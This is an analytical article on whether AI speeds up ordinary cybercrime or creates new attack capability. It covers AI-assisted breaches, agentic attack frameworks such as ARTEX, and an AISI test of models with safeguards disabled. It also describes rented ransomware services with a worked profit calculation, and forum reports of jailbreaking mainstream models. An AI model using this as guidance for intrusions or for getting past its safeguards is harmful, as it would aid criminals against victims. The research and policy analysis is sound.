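# AI and offensive cyber operations: faster ordinary crime or a new kind of capability?

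## What is the disagreement about?

Offensive cyber operations are attempts to get into other people's computer systems without permission to steal data, extort money, spy or cause damage. Criminals and governments ran them on a large scale long before language models existed. Attackers of nearly every kind now use AI for some of the work, and researchers, security companies and government agencies disagree about what this changes. On the *acceleration view*, AI mainly makes existing kinds of attack cheaper, faster and more numerous. On the *novel-capability view*, the main risk comes from AI that finds flaws and runs attacks in ways, or at levels, that human attackers could not.

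People on both sides cite a breach of the Mexican government. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 someone got into nine federal and state agencies with the help of two commercial AI products, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1. The security company Gambit investigated. It counted 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations among the stolen data, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. (Live Science describes a small group of attackers; other accounts of Gambit's findings have a single person.)

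Gambit's researchers saw the breach of nine Mexican government agencies as a change in what an attacker can do, a view reflected in the title of TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that, by their count, Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, at a pace human security teams could not match. Jiwon Lim reached the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lim describes a capable operator who used AI to scan hundreds of servers and rework attack code more quickly, but who still directed every stage. Opinion split similarly over a 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated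 cyber espionage campaign* (2025) called it a "fundamental shift", while the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, in CyberScoop, attributed it to off-the-shelf techniques.

Gambit's researchers and Lim hardly disagree about the facts of the Mexican case. The researchers emphasize how much one attacker got done, while Lim focuses on how much of that work a person still had to direct.

### Stages and terms

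An intrusion usually has four stages. In *reconnaissance*, the attacker finds out what systems the target has and who works there. In *initial access*, the attacker first gets into one of those systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, listed in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*: an attack on a public-facing application, a phishing message, the misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. The first machine breached rarely holds what the attacker wants, so the third stage is *movement inside the network*, in which the attacker collects passwords and eventually gains administrator powers. In the last stage, *theft or damage*, the attacker copies the data out, or encrypts it and demands a ransom. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, a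 public reference on attackers' methods, divides the sequence more finely in its entry on the 2025 espionage campaign, listing vulnerability discovery and data analysis as separate steps.

Many attempts may never get past the early stages, so an AI system that only speeds up reconnaissance may produce many more attempts but few more thefts. In October 2026 a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike tracks as VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity beyond the break-in at nine of them, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. There may be other, unconfirmed cases.

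A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. In August 2026, PaperCut, a program that manages printers, had two that together let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability, in this case by triggering the two PaperCut flaws together. An *n-day* is a vulnerability that is already public, and usually has a fix, but is still unpatched on some systems. The PaperCut flaws became n-days when they were disclosed, and a campaign that started four days later hit hundreds of organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

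A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has released a fix, so prompt patching doesn't help. Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS. Google counted at least 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, according to TechRadar. But attackers have long used zero-days without AI, and the increase doesn't by itself show that AI found them.

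An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take an action, read the result and choose the next action. For example, an agent might scan a server, find an outdated program and try a known flaw in it, whereas a chatbot that only drafts a phishing email is not an agent. *Agentic attack frameworks* coordinate one or more agents through several stages of an intrusion. The best known is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published in July 2026 as a tool for testing one's own defences. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one of their choice and sets the target. "Planner" and "worker" agents then divide up the job and carry it out.

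*Uplift* is the gain an attacker gets from AI over what the same attacker could do with everything else available. Attackers already have a lot available without AI, including free hacking tools and cybercrime-as-a-service, a market where specialists rent out parts of an attack. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, AI helped users write phishing emails with fewer language errors, produce routine code faster and fix failures faster. They could presumably have sent phishing emails without AI, so the uplift was the better language and the time saved.

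### The acceleration view at its strongest

Someone can hold the acceleration view and still think that AI matters. The case for it starts with what attackers have been seen to do. The NCSC's review of the year to August 2026 covers 337 incidents in which the agency had to step in. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses, and that none of the AI use that the agency observed enabled a new class of attack. Even state-linked intruders often exploited flaws that the victim could have patched in time.

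According to CSIS, 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software. Many successful operations use stolen or leaked passwords, and an attacker who can log in has little use for a zero-day. These attackers are short of time, and AI saves them time. Lim argues that the largest gains go to moderately skilled groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira or North Korea's state hackers, who know enough to check a model's output but never had the staff to match the speed and scale of the best. Less skilled criminals often can't tell when the AI has made a mistake. Lim says defenders who worry about AI-made zero-days while passwords leak are "preparing for the wrong fight".

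The view also has a decent forecasting record. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, the NCSC predicted that the threat to 2025 would come from the evolution of existing methods. It repeated the forecast for the period to 2027, saying that AI would enhance what attackers already do "rather than creating novel threat vectors", as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The incidents to August 2026 fit these forecasts, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because investigators can only classify the AI use that they detect, and records of past attacks only cover attackers using the models available at the time.

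### The novel-capability view at its strongest

The novel-capability view rests mainly on the second of those gaps. A *hardened target*, meaning a system with prompt patching, monitoring and restricted access, is protected partly because few people can find a way through it and their time is expensive. An agent with that skill would remove the shortage, since anyone with access could run many copies of it at once. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation by the US National Academies, argues that AI is changing the structure of cyber operations as well as their speed. Agents could probe very large numbers of systems, try rare cases that a human would skip and keep changing tactics, while defenders still have to coordinate across teams and install fixes without breaking anything.

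The best evidence so far comes from a laboratory test, whose results were published on 1 December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The test used Zero Energy, AISI's hardest *cyber range* (a simulated network for testing attack ability). It imitates a research company with good defences, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra started with a network connection but no passwords for the company's network. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and gave them no further guidance. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models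 formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The result has limits because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. These caveats are strong reasons not to conclude that AI can break into well-staffed companies in 2026, but they do less to explain why one model always failed on this network and a later one always succeeded.

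Within a month, the NCSC reported in a review that AI had enabled no new class of attack, then warned of a leap in capability in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Both can be true, because the review covers what attackers did up to August and the warning concerns what a model can do in a test. Much of the dispute is about the gap between the two: how soon ordinary attackers will have the capabilities that laboratories have, and whether they will bother to use them while old passwords still work. Lim concedes that the gap is significant "for now".

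### Four claims in one

According to the NCSC's review, as quoted by ITPro, AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale". Phrases like this combine claims that need different evidence, and none of them amounts to the claim that AI makes new attacks possible.

The claim that AI leads to *more attacks* is about how many attacks occur. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025. CSIS repeats the figure but cautions that most of those attacks used existing methods. The figure also combines growth in attacks with growth in AI use, so it would rise even if the same attackers launched no more attacks than before but started using AI.

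The *cheaper attacks* claim is that AI lowers the cost of each successful attack. *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that in a laboratory test by the Dutch national cyber security centre, ARTEX took over an outdated GitLab server, which stores and manages code, in 35 minutes for about €2. Lower costs will probably lead to more attacks, but only if the cost of breaking in was what held attackers back.

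*Less skilled attackers* is a claim about who can carry out attacks. Gareth Cox of the security company Horizon3 says in The Straits Times' *AI tool Artex hijacked for hacking globally, drawing FBI warning* that because of AI, attacks no longer need skilled people. Lim's account, in which mid-level groups gain the most, suggests otherwise. Lim also calls the Mexican operator capable, so that case does not show AI making a beginner dangerous.

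The two views differ most sharply on whether AI makes possible attacks that nobody could mount before. This is also the hardest claim to establish, because a model that solves a cyber range without help has not necessarily done anything a skilled human team couldn't.

Some of the disagreement over ARTEX, an AI offensive framework, comes from confusing whether attack techniques are new with who can carry out attacks. Microsoft's researchers point out that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts such frameworks as a "third wave" of AI-driven threats because they let poorly resourced criminals carry out complex attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports both judgements, which are compatible.

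### What each view predicts

| | Acceleration view | Novel-capability view |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Mostly the same criminals and state groups, with mid-level groups gaining most | Whoever first gets unrestricted use of the strongest models, including people who could never have staffed such an attack |
| Which flaws they use | n-days, stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services | Zero-days, and chains of small flaws that nobody had joined up |
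| How losses are spread | Many small and medium losses, mainly among poorly defended victims | Fewer but far larger losses, some at hardened targets or through widely shared software |
| Where human labour remains | Directing the stages, checking the AI's output, collecting the money | Setting the goal, and perhaps little else |

The same case can support different views on different rows. Google's researchers found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It compares software before and after a patch, writes an exploit for the flaw that the patch fixes, and launches it. According to TechRadar, Google says the program does all this without supervision. That would support the novel-capability view on labour but the acceleration view on flaws, because the flaws were already public. The labour part is in doubt, though, because Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group has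 said, according to iTnews, that there is no evidence yet of hacking with no human in the loop.

### Why the answer matters

A hospital's IT department would do much the same work whichever view is right. Haigh admits that none of the advice he attached to the Zero Energy result is new, only more urgent. The answer matters more to people who rank AI risks and decide how much to spend on each. If AI mainly speeds up ordinary crime, cyber belongs with fraud, as a large, continuous harm spread across many victims that better passwords and faster patching would reduce. If AI provides a new kind of capability, cyber belongs with the risks where misuse of a single model could cause damage on a national scale. That would make a much stronger case for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which developers require extra safeguards.

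The views also differ on whether to restrict access to the strongest models. VAPOR PANDA ran ARTEX mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so withholding the best American model would have done little to stop it. Restrictions make more sense for abilities that only a few models have, though the National Academies experts expect even those restrictions to work only temporarily.

The two concerns also call for different tests. Someone worried about acceleration would try models that criminals already use on badly maintained systems and measure time, cost and how much a mediocre attacker gains. The Dutch test measured time and cost in much this way. Someone worried about novel capability would take the strongest model, switch off its safeguards and try it on a hardened range. Neither test is much use for the other purpose. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help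 a human attacker, so Zero Energy provides no figure for uplift, and a €2 break-in on an outdated server doesn't show how AI would perform against hardened targets. There is also no agreed way to combine such results. The National Academies experts found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities or tracking how they change.

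## How does ordinary cybercrime work, and what can criminals already buy?

Ordinary criminals can rent most of what they need for an attack without using AI, so the baseline for measuring AI's uplift is high. In *commodity cybercrime*, criminals use widely available tools and services, build very little themselves, and target whoever is easy to reach.

### From hobbyists to a market

The first hackers were students who experimented with university mainframes in the late 1950s, which was not yet illicit. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) describes how criminal hacking grew from the 1980s as computers spread. Cybercrime for profit took off around 2000, when online marketplaces for stolen data attracted hundreds and sometimes thousands of members. The account draws on seven years of fieldwork in 20 countries and interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and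 former cybercriminals.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* how cybercrime tools turned into services. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people wrote their own tools and used them to break into company and government networks. Later arrivals used tools that other people had written, often without understanding them. The tools were hard to use, so buyers also paid for help setting them up. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and rent out access, a model known as *cybercrime-as-a-service*. Collier, Clayton and colleagues point out in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that someone who wants to send spam no longer has to hijack thousands of computers first, because a specialist will do it for a fee.

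Such a market is surprising because the traders hide their names, can't take a dispute to court and can't easily threaten each other with violence. Lusthaus looks for the explanation in reputation and in how marketplaces enforce their own rules. Criminals can also pay for escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, lists escrow among the services for sale.

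Some statistical evidence suggests that criminals specialise. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied 50,761 accounts in nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. They divided fraud into six steps, from technical tools to laundering, and found that 71.6% of users posted about only one of them. This figure probably overstates how specialised criminals are, because many users posted only briefly, and someone who posts once can appear under only one step.

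### The main services

*Ransomware* is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its developers often run affiliate programmes, in which outsiders carry out the attacks and share the ransom. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the latest cybercrime assessment from the EU's police agency, almost anyone can sign up for a public programme. A programme can provide a tool for assembling the malware, ways to deliver it, software for monitoring the victim, a website for leaking stolen data, negotiators and a channel for laundering the payment. Affiliates therefore don't need to write reliable malware or run a leak site, which takes a lot of resources.

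Qilin, a dominant ransomware group in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80–85% of each ransom, one of the highest shares on offer. LockBit, which has been trying to recover from a 2024 police takedown, charges a little over €400 (about $500) for access to version 5.0 of its software. In August 2025 the group DragonForce announced an extra service that analyses the stolen data and prepares call scripts and letters to pressure the victim. DragonForce markets the service mainly to affiliates who attack high-revenue companies, and the fee can exceed 20% of the ransom.

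Recent official prices are much harder to find for the other services.

*Initial access brokers* break into networks and sell access to them, often as working logins for the remote-desktop or virtual private network (VPN) systems that staff use to connect remotely. The buyer can then skip the first two stages of an intrusion, reconnaissance and initial access. Brokers also work directly with ransomware groups. In 2023 members of Scattered Spider, a mostly English-speaking hacking collective, claimed to have supplied access to British and American corporations through the affiliate programme of the ransomware group ALPHV.

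*Phishing kits* supply fake login pages and the servers behind them. The trade publication Professional Security describes hosted kits that include templates, infrastructure and maintenance, so the customer only has to get the messages to victims. Criminals can also rent help with delivering them. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who ran at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, with phone numbers registered to people in more than 80 countries. Customers used the service to create over 49 million online accounts, and most of the fraud that relied on it involved phishing.

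*Credential logs* are collections of passwords and other login data that infostealer malware has copied from infected computers. An attacker once had to configure the malware, keep servers running and sort the stolen data by hand. Sellers now do this and present the results in a dashboard. In November 2025, a police operation coordinated by Europol took down infrastructure involving hundreds of thousands of infected computers and millions of stolen credentials. Brokers, ransomware affiliates and fraudsters all buy the logs, which helps explain why so many intrusions begin with a valid password.

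*Botnets* are networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Smokeloader, which the same series of police operations disrupted, worked on a pay-per-install basis. Customers paid for access to already infected machines, then used them to record keystrokes, mine cryptocurrency or install ransomware. Other operators, known as booters, rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. These attacks take the customer very little effort, though Europol adds that most targets have working defences and the damage is often low.

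*Money laundering* services hide where a payment came from. A mixer pools cryptocurrency from many users so that investigators can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. Police closed one mixer, Cryptomixer, in November 2025, after it had processed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016. Launderers also move funds quickly between cryptocurrency networks. Finally, someone has to turn the money into something spendable, for instance at a desk that exchanges cryptocurrency for cash.

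Some of the strongest groups don't rent tools or services. Europol describes closed ransomware groups whose members have probably worked together for years, write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. They leave fewer traces for police because their names are less likely to appear in data seized or leaked from a criminal supplier.

### An extortion attack from rented parts

Suppose someone with no malware of their own extorts a $100,000 ransom from a medium-sized company. They buy access to the company's network from a broker, join a ransomware programme and pay a launderer. Two of the prices below, LockBit's entry fee and the upper end of Qilin's cut, are Europol figures used here to represent a typical platform. The other two prices and the ransom are assumptions for illustration.

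| Item | When it falls due | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the company's network | Before the attack | $2,000 | Assumed |
| Entry to the ransomware programme | Before the attack | $500 | LockBit 5.0, from Europol |
| Platform's share of the ransom, 20% | If the victim pays | $20,000 | Qilin, from Europol |
| Laundering, 10% | If the victim pays | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Total | | $32,500 | |

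The attacker keeps $67,500. Only $2,500 of the cost comes before the attack, and the attacker owes nothing more if the victim refuses to pay. A paid ransom leaves $70,000 after the platform and the launderer take their shares, so on these numbers the attacker breaks even if about one victim in 28 pays. Adding an extortion service like DragonForce's, at another 20%, would reduce that $70,000 to $50,000. To be worth buying, the service would have to make victims 40% more likely to pay or get larger ransoms from them.

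The sum leaves out the attacker's own time, and there is plenty of work left. The attacker has to:

- pick a victim and check that the broker's access works
- move through an unfamiliar network and gain administrator powers without anyone noticing
- find data that the company would pay to keep private, and copy it out
- launch the encryption
- negotiate, or supervise whoever does
- collect the money and cash it out.

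If the attacker values the work this takes at $5,000 per victim, the cost of an attempt triples, and the attacker breaks even only if one victim in nine pays. Under these assumptions, labour costs twice as much as everything the attacker must buy up front.

### Why rented crime is the baseline for uplift

AI could help criminals much more with the labour that nobody rents out than with services they can already buy cheaply. Criminals can get ransomware for about $500, or reuse leaked source code from older groups, as DragonForce and others already do. In the example, a model that writes working ransomware would therefore save at most $500 per attack, unless it could also replace the leak site, the negotiators and the other services that the platform's share pays for. A model that halved the attacker's own work would save $2,500 on every attempt, including the failed ones. The attacker could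 then break even with one paying victim in 14 instead of one in nine, which would make some additional companies worth attacking.

Renting criminal services carries risks that the price doesn't reflect. Europol says exit scams, in which a marketplace's administrators shut it down and disappear with users' money, are endemic. Suppliers also get raided or hacked. A breach of LockBit in May 2025 exposed its negotiations with victims. An attacker who could replace a supplier with an AI model would avoid some of these risks, even if the model did the job no better.

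The second question is how much skill the market has removed. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, by Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, says that renting has cut the skill barrier to near zero. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that the number of attacks has been limited by the supply of skilled human labour rather than by a shortage of weak targets. They cite British government figures in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They infer from the abundance of easy targets that criminals must be short of trained people. They also point to Conti, a defunct ransomware group, which advertised jobs that required considerable training.

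Both are probably right, but about different crimes. Paying someone to flood a website with traffic takes no skill, while taking over a company's network still takes someone who can understand it. Murphy and Stone's evidence is indirect, though. Many poorly defended companies could also escape attack because criminals struggle to turn access into money. If so, more skilled intruders, human or artificial, would add less than Murphy and Stone expect.

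### How criminal innovations grow

Ross Anderson and his co-authors built a model for this kind of question. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, treat criminals as entrepreneurs and ask what lets a new kind of crime start, grow and level off. Their model has six stages, which Hughes and colleagues later used to study AI. Ransomware makes a convenient illustration:

1. *Preconditions* make the crime possible. Ransomware gangs needed a way to collect money from strangers in other countries, and cryptocurrency provided one.
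2. *Barriers to entry*, such as skill or scarce equipment, keep most people out. For ransomware this once meant writing the software.
3. *Pathways to scale* allow a scheme to grow beyond its first users. Affiliate programmes let a small group of developers profit from far more attacks than they could carry out themselves.
4. *Bottlenecks* slow the growth. A gang with many victims has to negotiate with all of them and launder every payment.
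5. *Weak defence* gives the crime room. Defenders may be absent, or unable to act in time, as when police need slow cross-border requests to take down a malicious website.
6. *Saturation* sets a limit. Gangs compete for the same infected machines, customers and victims.

According to the paper's own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, criminals can't raise venture capital or sell shares as legitimate businesses can, so they have to pay for new products out of profits, like "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". That makes revenue sharing attractive. In the worked example, the affiliate needed $2,500 to start an attack whose full cost was $32,500.

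The model is based on case studies and experience and includes no numbers. It is more useful for asking what a new tool would change. If AI lowers a barrier that rented services have already lowered, more beginners will start and get stuck at the same bottleneck. If AI relieves the bottleneck, existing gangs can grow without recruiting anyone. AI could also change the preconditions by making possible a crime that nobody could commit before, which is what worries people who hold the novel-capability view.

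### Little invention and much dull work

Hughes and colleagues argue that new classes of vulnerability and new methods of attack rarely come from the criminal market. They come mostly from universities, security companies and government agencies, which have the money, skills and equipment for research. Criminals are better at adapting mature technology and inventing business models. Ransomware programmes that share revenue and DragonForce's menu of extortion letters are both commercial innovations.

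Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that nearly every cybercrime gets reported as "sophisticated", and argue that the people involved have incentives to describe run-of-the-mill events this way. For example, a company that lost its customers' data has reason to blame highly skilled attackers rather than an old password.

Cl0p, one of the closed ransomware groups, is an exception and has systematically exploited zero-days. Another exception is REvil, which in 2021 attacked Kaseya, a company that supplies software updates to other organisations, and used those updates to deliver ransomware to Kaseya's customers. Lusthaus calls this attack a leap forward in ransomware tactics. Such attacks are rare, but a handful of inventive groups can do a lot of damage.

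For most of the market, though, the hard part is running the business. Hughes and colleagues name administration, cashing out and customer management as a key barrier to growth, especially since police and internet companies keep interfering with all three. Servers go down, and customers complain that they can't configure what they've rented. According to *Crime is boring*, criminal businesses hand much of the tedious maintenance to poorly paid contractors.

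So AI's hacking abilities alone don't show how useful it is to criminals. Criminals also need customer support, translation and bookkeeping, and they can use the same AI products that legitimate companies use for these tasks. AI that can find zero-days could matter a great deal to a group like Cl0p, which has exploited them in its attacks, but it wouldn't help a gang whose problem is a backlog of support requests.

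### What the crime costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the latest American figures, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People filed just over a million complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% on 2024. The table gives selected figures, with averages calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
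|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 |
| Data breach | 3,963 | $435 million | $109,800 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
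| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

Fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, come from cryptocurrency scams. These scams are an extreme example of crime that depends mainly on human time. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of them by forcing trafficked people to spend long periods winning a victim's trust.

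The five crime types the FBI classes as cyber threats (botnets, data breaches, malware, ransomware and phone number hijacking) account for $518 million in reported losses, or 2.5% of the total. That share is certainly too low, because the ransomware figure normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and repair costs, and some victims report no loss. It also misses cases that companies take directly to an FBI field office. The average of $9,000 per ransomware complaint mostly reflects these gaps, so the table doesn't show whether intrusions do less harm than fraud.

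European totals are less clear. Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts EU losses from cyber-enabled fraud that year at $64.1 billion. This is over three times the FBI's total for all internet crime, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Lusthaus warns that reliable statistics are scarce and that security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

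The FBI marked 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true share could be quite different. The longer trend is also hard to attribute to AI. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, but have grown more slowly since, by 21% to 33% a year.

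## What has AI changed for ordinary cybercriminals?

So far AI has helped ordinary criminals most with bots, spam and low-level fraud, much of which they had already automated. There is far less evidence that it has turned beginners into capable hackers. Two studies of criminals' forums support this conclusion, but some cases from Anthropic's records complicate it, partly because they involve things people might not mention on a forum.

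### Two ways AI could change cybercrime

Hughes and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases at opposite ends of the range of possible disruption. They call the more disruptive one the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this case, one person runs a "crime gang in a box", in which AI agents do work that now takes several specialists. People would still have to do some of the work, because improvised tools break, police and internet companies interfere, and rival gangs would fight over the same infected machines and servers.

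The mild case is "vibercrime", named after *vibe coding*, in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. In this case, skilled criminals become somewhat more productive and more beginners join, using fragile tools they don't understand, but cybercrime otherwise stays the same.

To see which case was closer to reality, the researchers used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept the whole thread whenever one post matched. This gave them 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

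There was too much to read in full, so the researchers drew three samples. The first had 300 random threads, and the second had 300 spread across topics identified by a statistical model. For the third, they used a small language model to select 2,603 threads that seemed to concern AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The team later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another sample of 575 threads.

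The choice of threads strongly affected the findings. The threads the language model picked were longer and more obviously about AI coding, but on their own they would have been wholly misleading. The other two samples revealed uses of AI that were more common but that the model had not been told to look for. A study that searches only for AI-assisted hacking will therefore probably overstate how common it is.

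### Coding help for people who can already code

From 2023, sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT, supposedly free of safeguards and trained on criminal material. Forum users begged for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone reported useful results. People who claimed to have built one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could do as well with a jailbroken ChatGPT. In a study reviewed by Hughes and colleagues, Lin and others found that 212 criminal AI services ran on only eight underlying services.

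Interest then moved to *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards. After late 2024, users complained that these were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Models that run on the user's own computer don't have this problem, since nobody can update them remotely, but users found them slower and much less capable. The researchers, who are critical of AI companies in general, conclude that the safeguards work fairly well. A determined person can still get around them, but the effort makes it harder to build a large criminal business on a mainstream model.

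The people who benefited from AI mostly used it for ordinary programming, often in their day jobs or hobby projects. One had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Less knowledgeable users couldn't tell which part of the code had broken or what to ask for to fix it. When someone posted a guide to disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, another user replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst would only need to work an hour a day.

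Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of AI discovering a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving malicious code. For most purposes, beginners did better with ready-made scripts from the forums than with AI. This is roughly what one would expect in a market where people with little skill can already rent attacks.

In January 2026, forum users began to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. But beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. In a typical thread now, someone announces a finished AI-built project, then complains that it doesn't make any money. In one discussion of personal finances, users mentioned topping up their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Large-scale adoption is therefore poor evidence of widespread uplift, at least for the kind of criminal who posts on these forums.

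The researchers also looked for signs of the Stand-Alone Complex and found few. Before 2026 there was almost no discussion of using agents to run the logistics of cybercrime, such as managing botnets or cashing out, and no market for services that would do this. Agents came up in 2026, but mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots.

### Bots, spam and romance fraud

AI has had a clearer effect on schemes that earn very little per attempt and so depend on volume. One is to fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money. A forum user explained how to have a language model turn each entry in a list of local doctors into sentences, producing hundreds of pages that look like real content.

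The same technology has also hurt this business. Operators blame falling revenue on people asking chatbots instead of searching, and on the AI summaries that Google puts above its results. They respond by producing even more pages, each of which earns less. This would count as saturation in Anderson et al.'s model of criminal innovation. AI-generated spam can therefore increase greatly while profits stay flat or fall.

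Bot operators use AI to make automated accounts look human. They were already adding random delays and mixing in manual activity to avoid bans, and generated text adds more variety. Since January 2026, forum users have also talked much more about phone farms, which are collections of real phones used to get around platforms' device checks. Phone farms existed before AI, but Hughes and colleagues think the AI wave has made them more prominent.

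Romance scammers, and people who sell sexual chats under a false identity, use AI to try to talk to more victims at once or to make better material for a few. Many also want to use it to pass identity checks on social media sites. One user claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice, fake verification photos showing the victim's name and, in rare cases, hold live video calls with a false face.

It's unclear how much money this brings in. Some scammers complain that lonely people now go straight to AI companions, and that the rest suspect everyone of being a bot. One user who worked with a real woman was advised to advertise that fact and charge more.

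AI has also made fake nude images, which used to take skill to produce, cheap to buy. In 2023 one seller offered images of any woman at $1 each, or 90 for $75. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough test of AI companies' safeguards, because few people would pay for something that a mainstream product made freely. They consider this kind of harassment more urgent than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

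### Phishing and impersonation

Defenders have long caught mass phishing by recognising text that criminals reuse. AI lets the sender vary every message and write it in good English or any other language. Hughes and colleagues rank convincing phishing emails and conversations among the larger effects of AI on cybercrime, well above any effect on hacking.

It is harder to say how much more criminals earn as a result. Lin and his co-authors used the criminal AI services they studied to generate phishing emails and websites, then tested them on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Such a trial can measure how often a message fools someone. But a gang also has to get the message past filters and turn the stolen password into money, and it may already have a template that works well enough. Hughes and colleagues are wary of laboratory tests in general for this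 reason, and point out that some highly complex attacks have worked in laboratories for years but still hardly feature in real crime.

People on the forums talk a lot about using cloned voices and faked video to defraud companies, but they mostly repeat news reports. More professional groups probably commit this kind of fraud, and they don't discuss it in public.

Victims whose internet crime complaints the FBI marked as AI-related in 2025 reported losing about $40,000 on average, roughly twice the average for all internet crime complaints that year. This might mean that AI makes fraud more lucrative, or that criminals use AI most in investment scams, where losses were already high. The $40,000 average covers all AI-related complaints, so it doesn't measure losses from voice and video impersonation alone.

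### AI talk on a fraud forum

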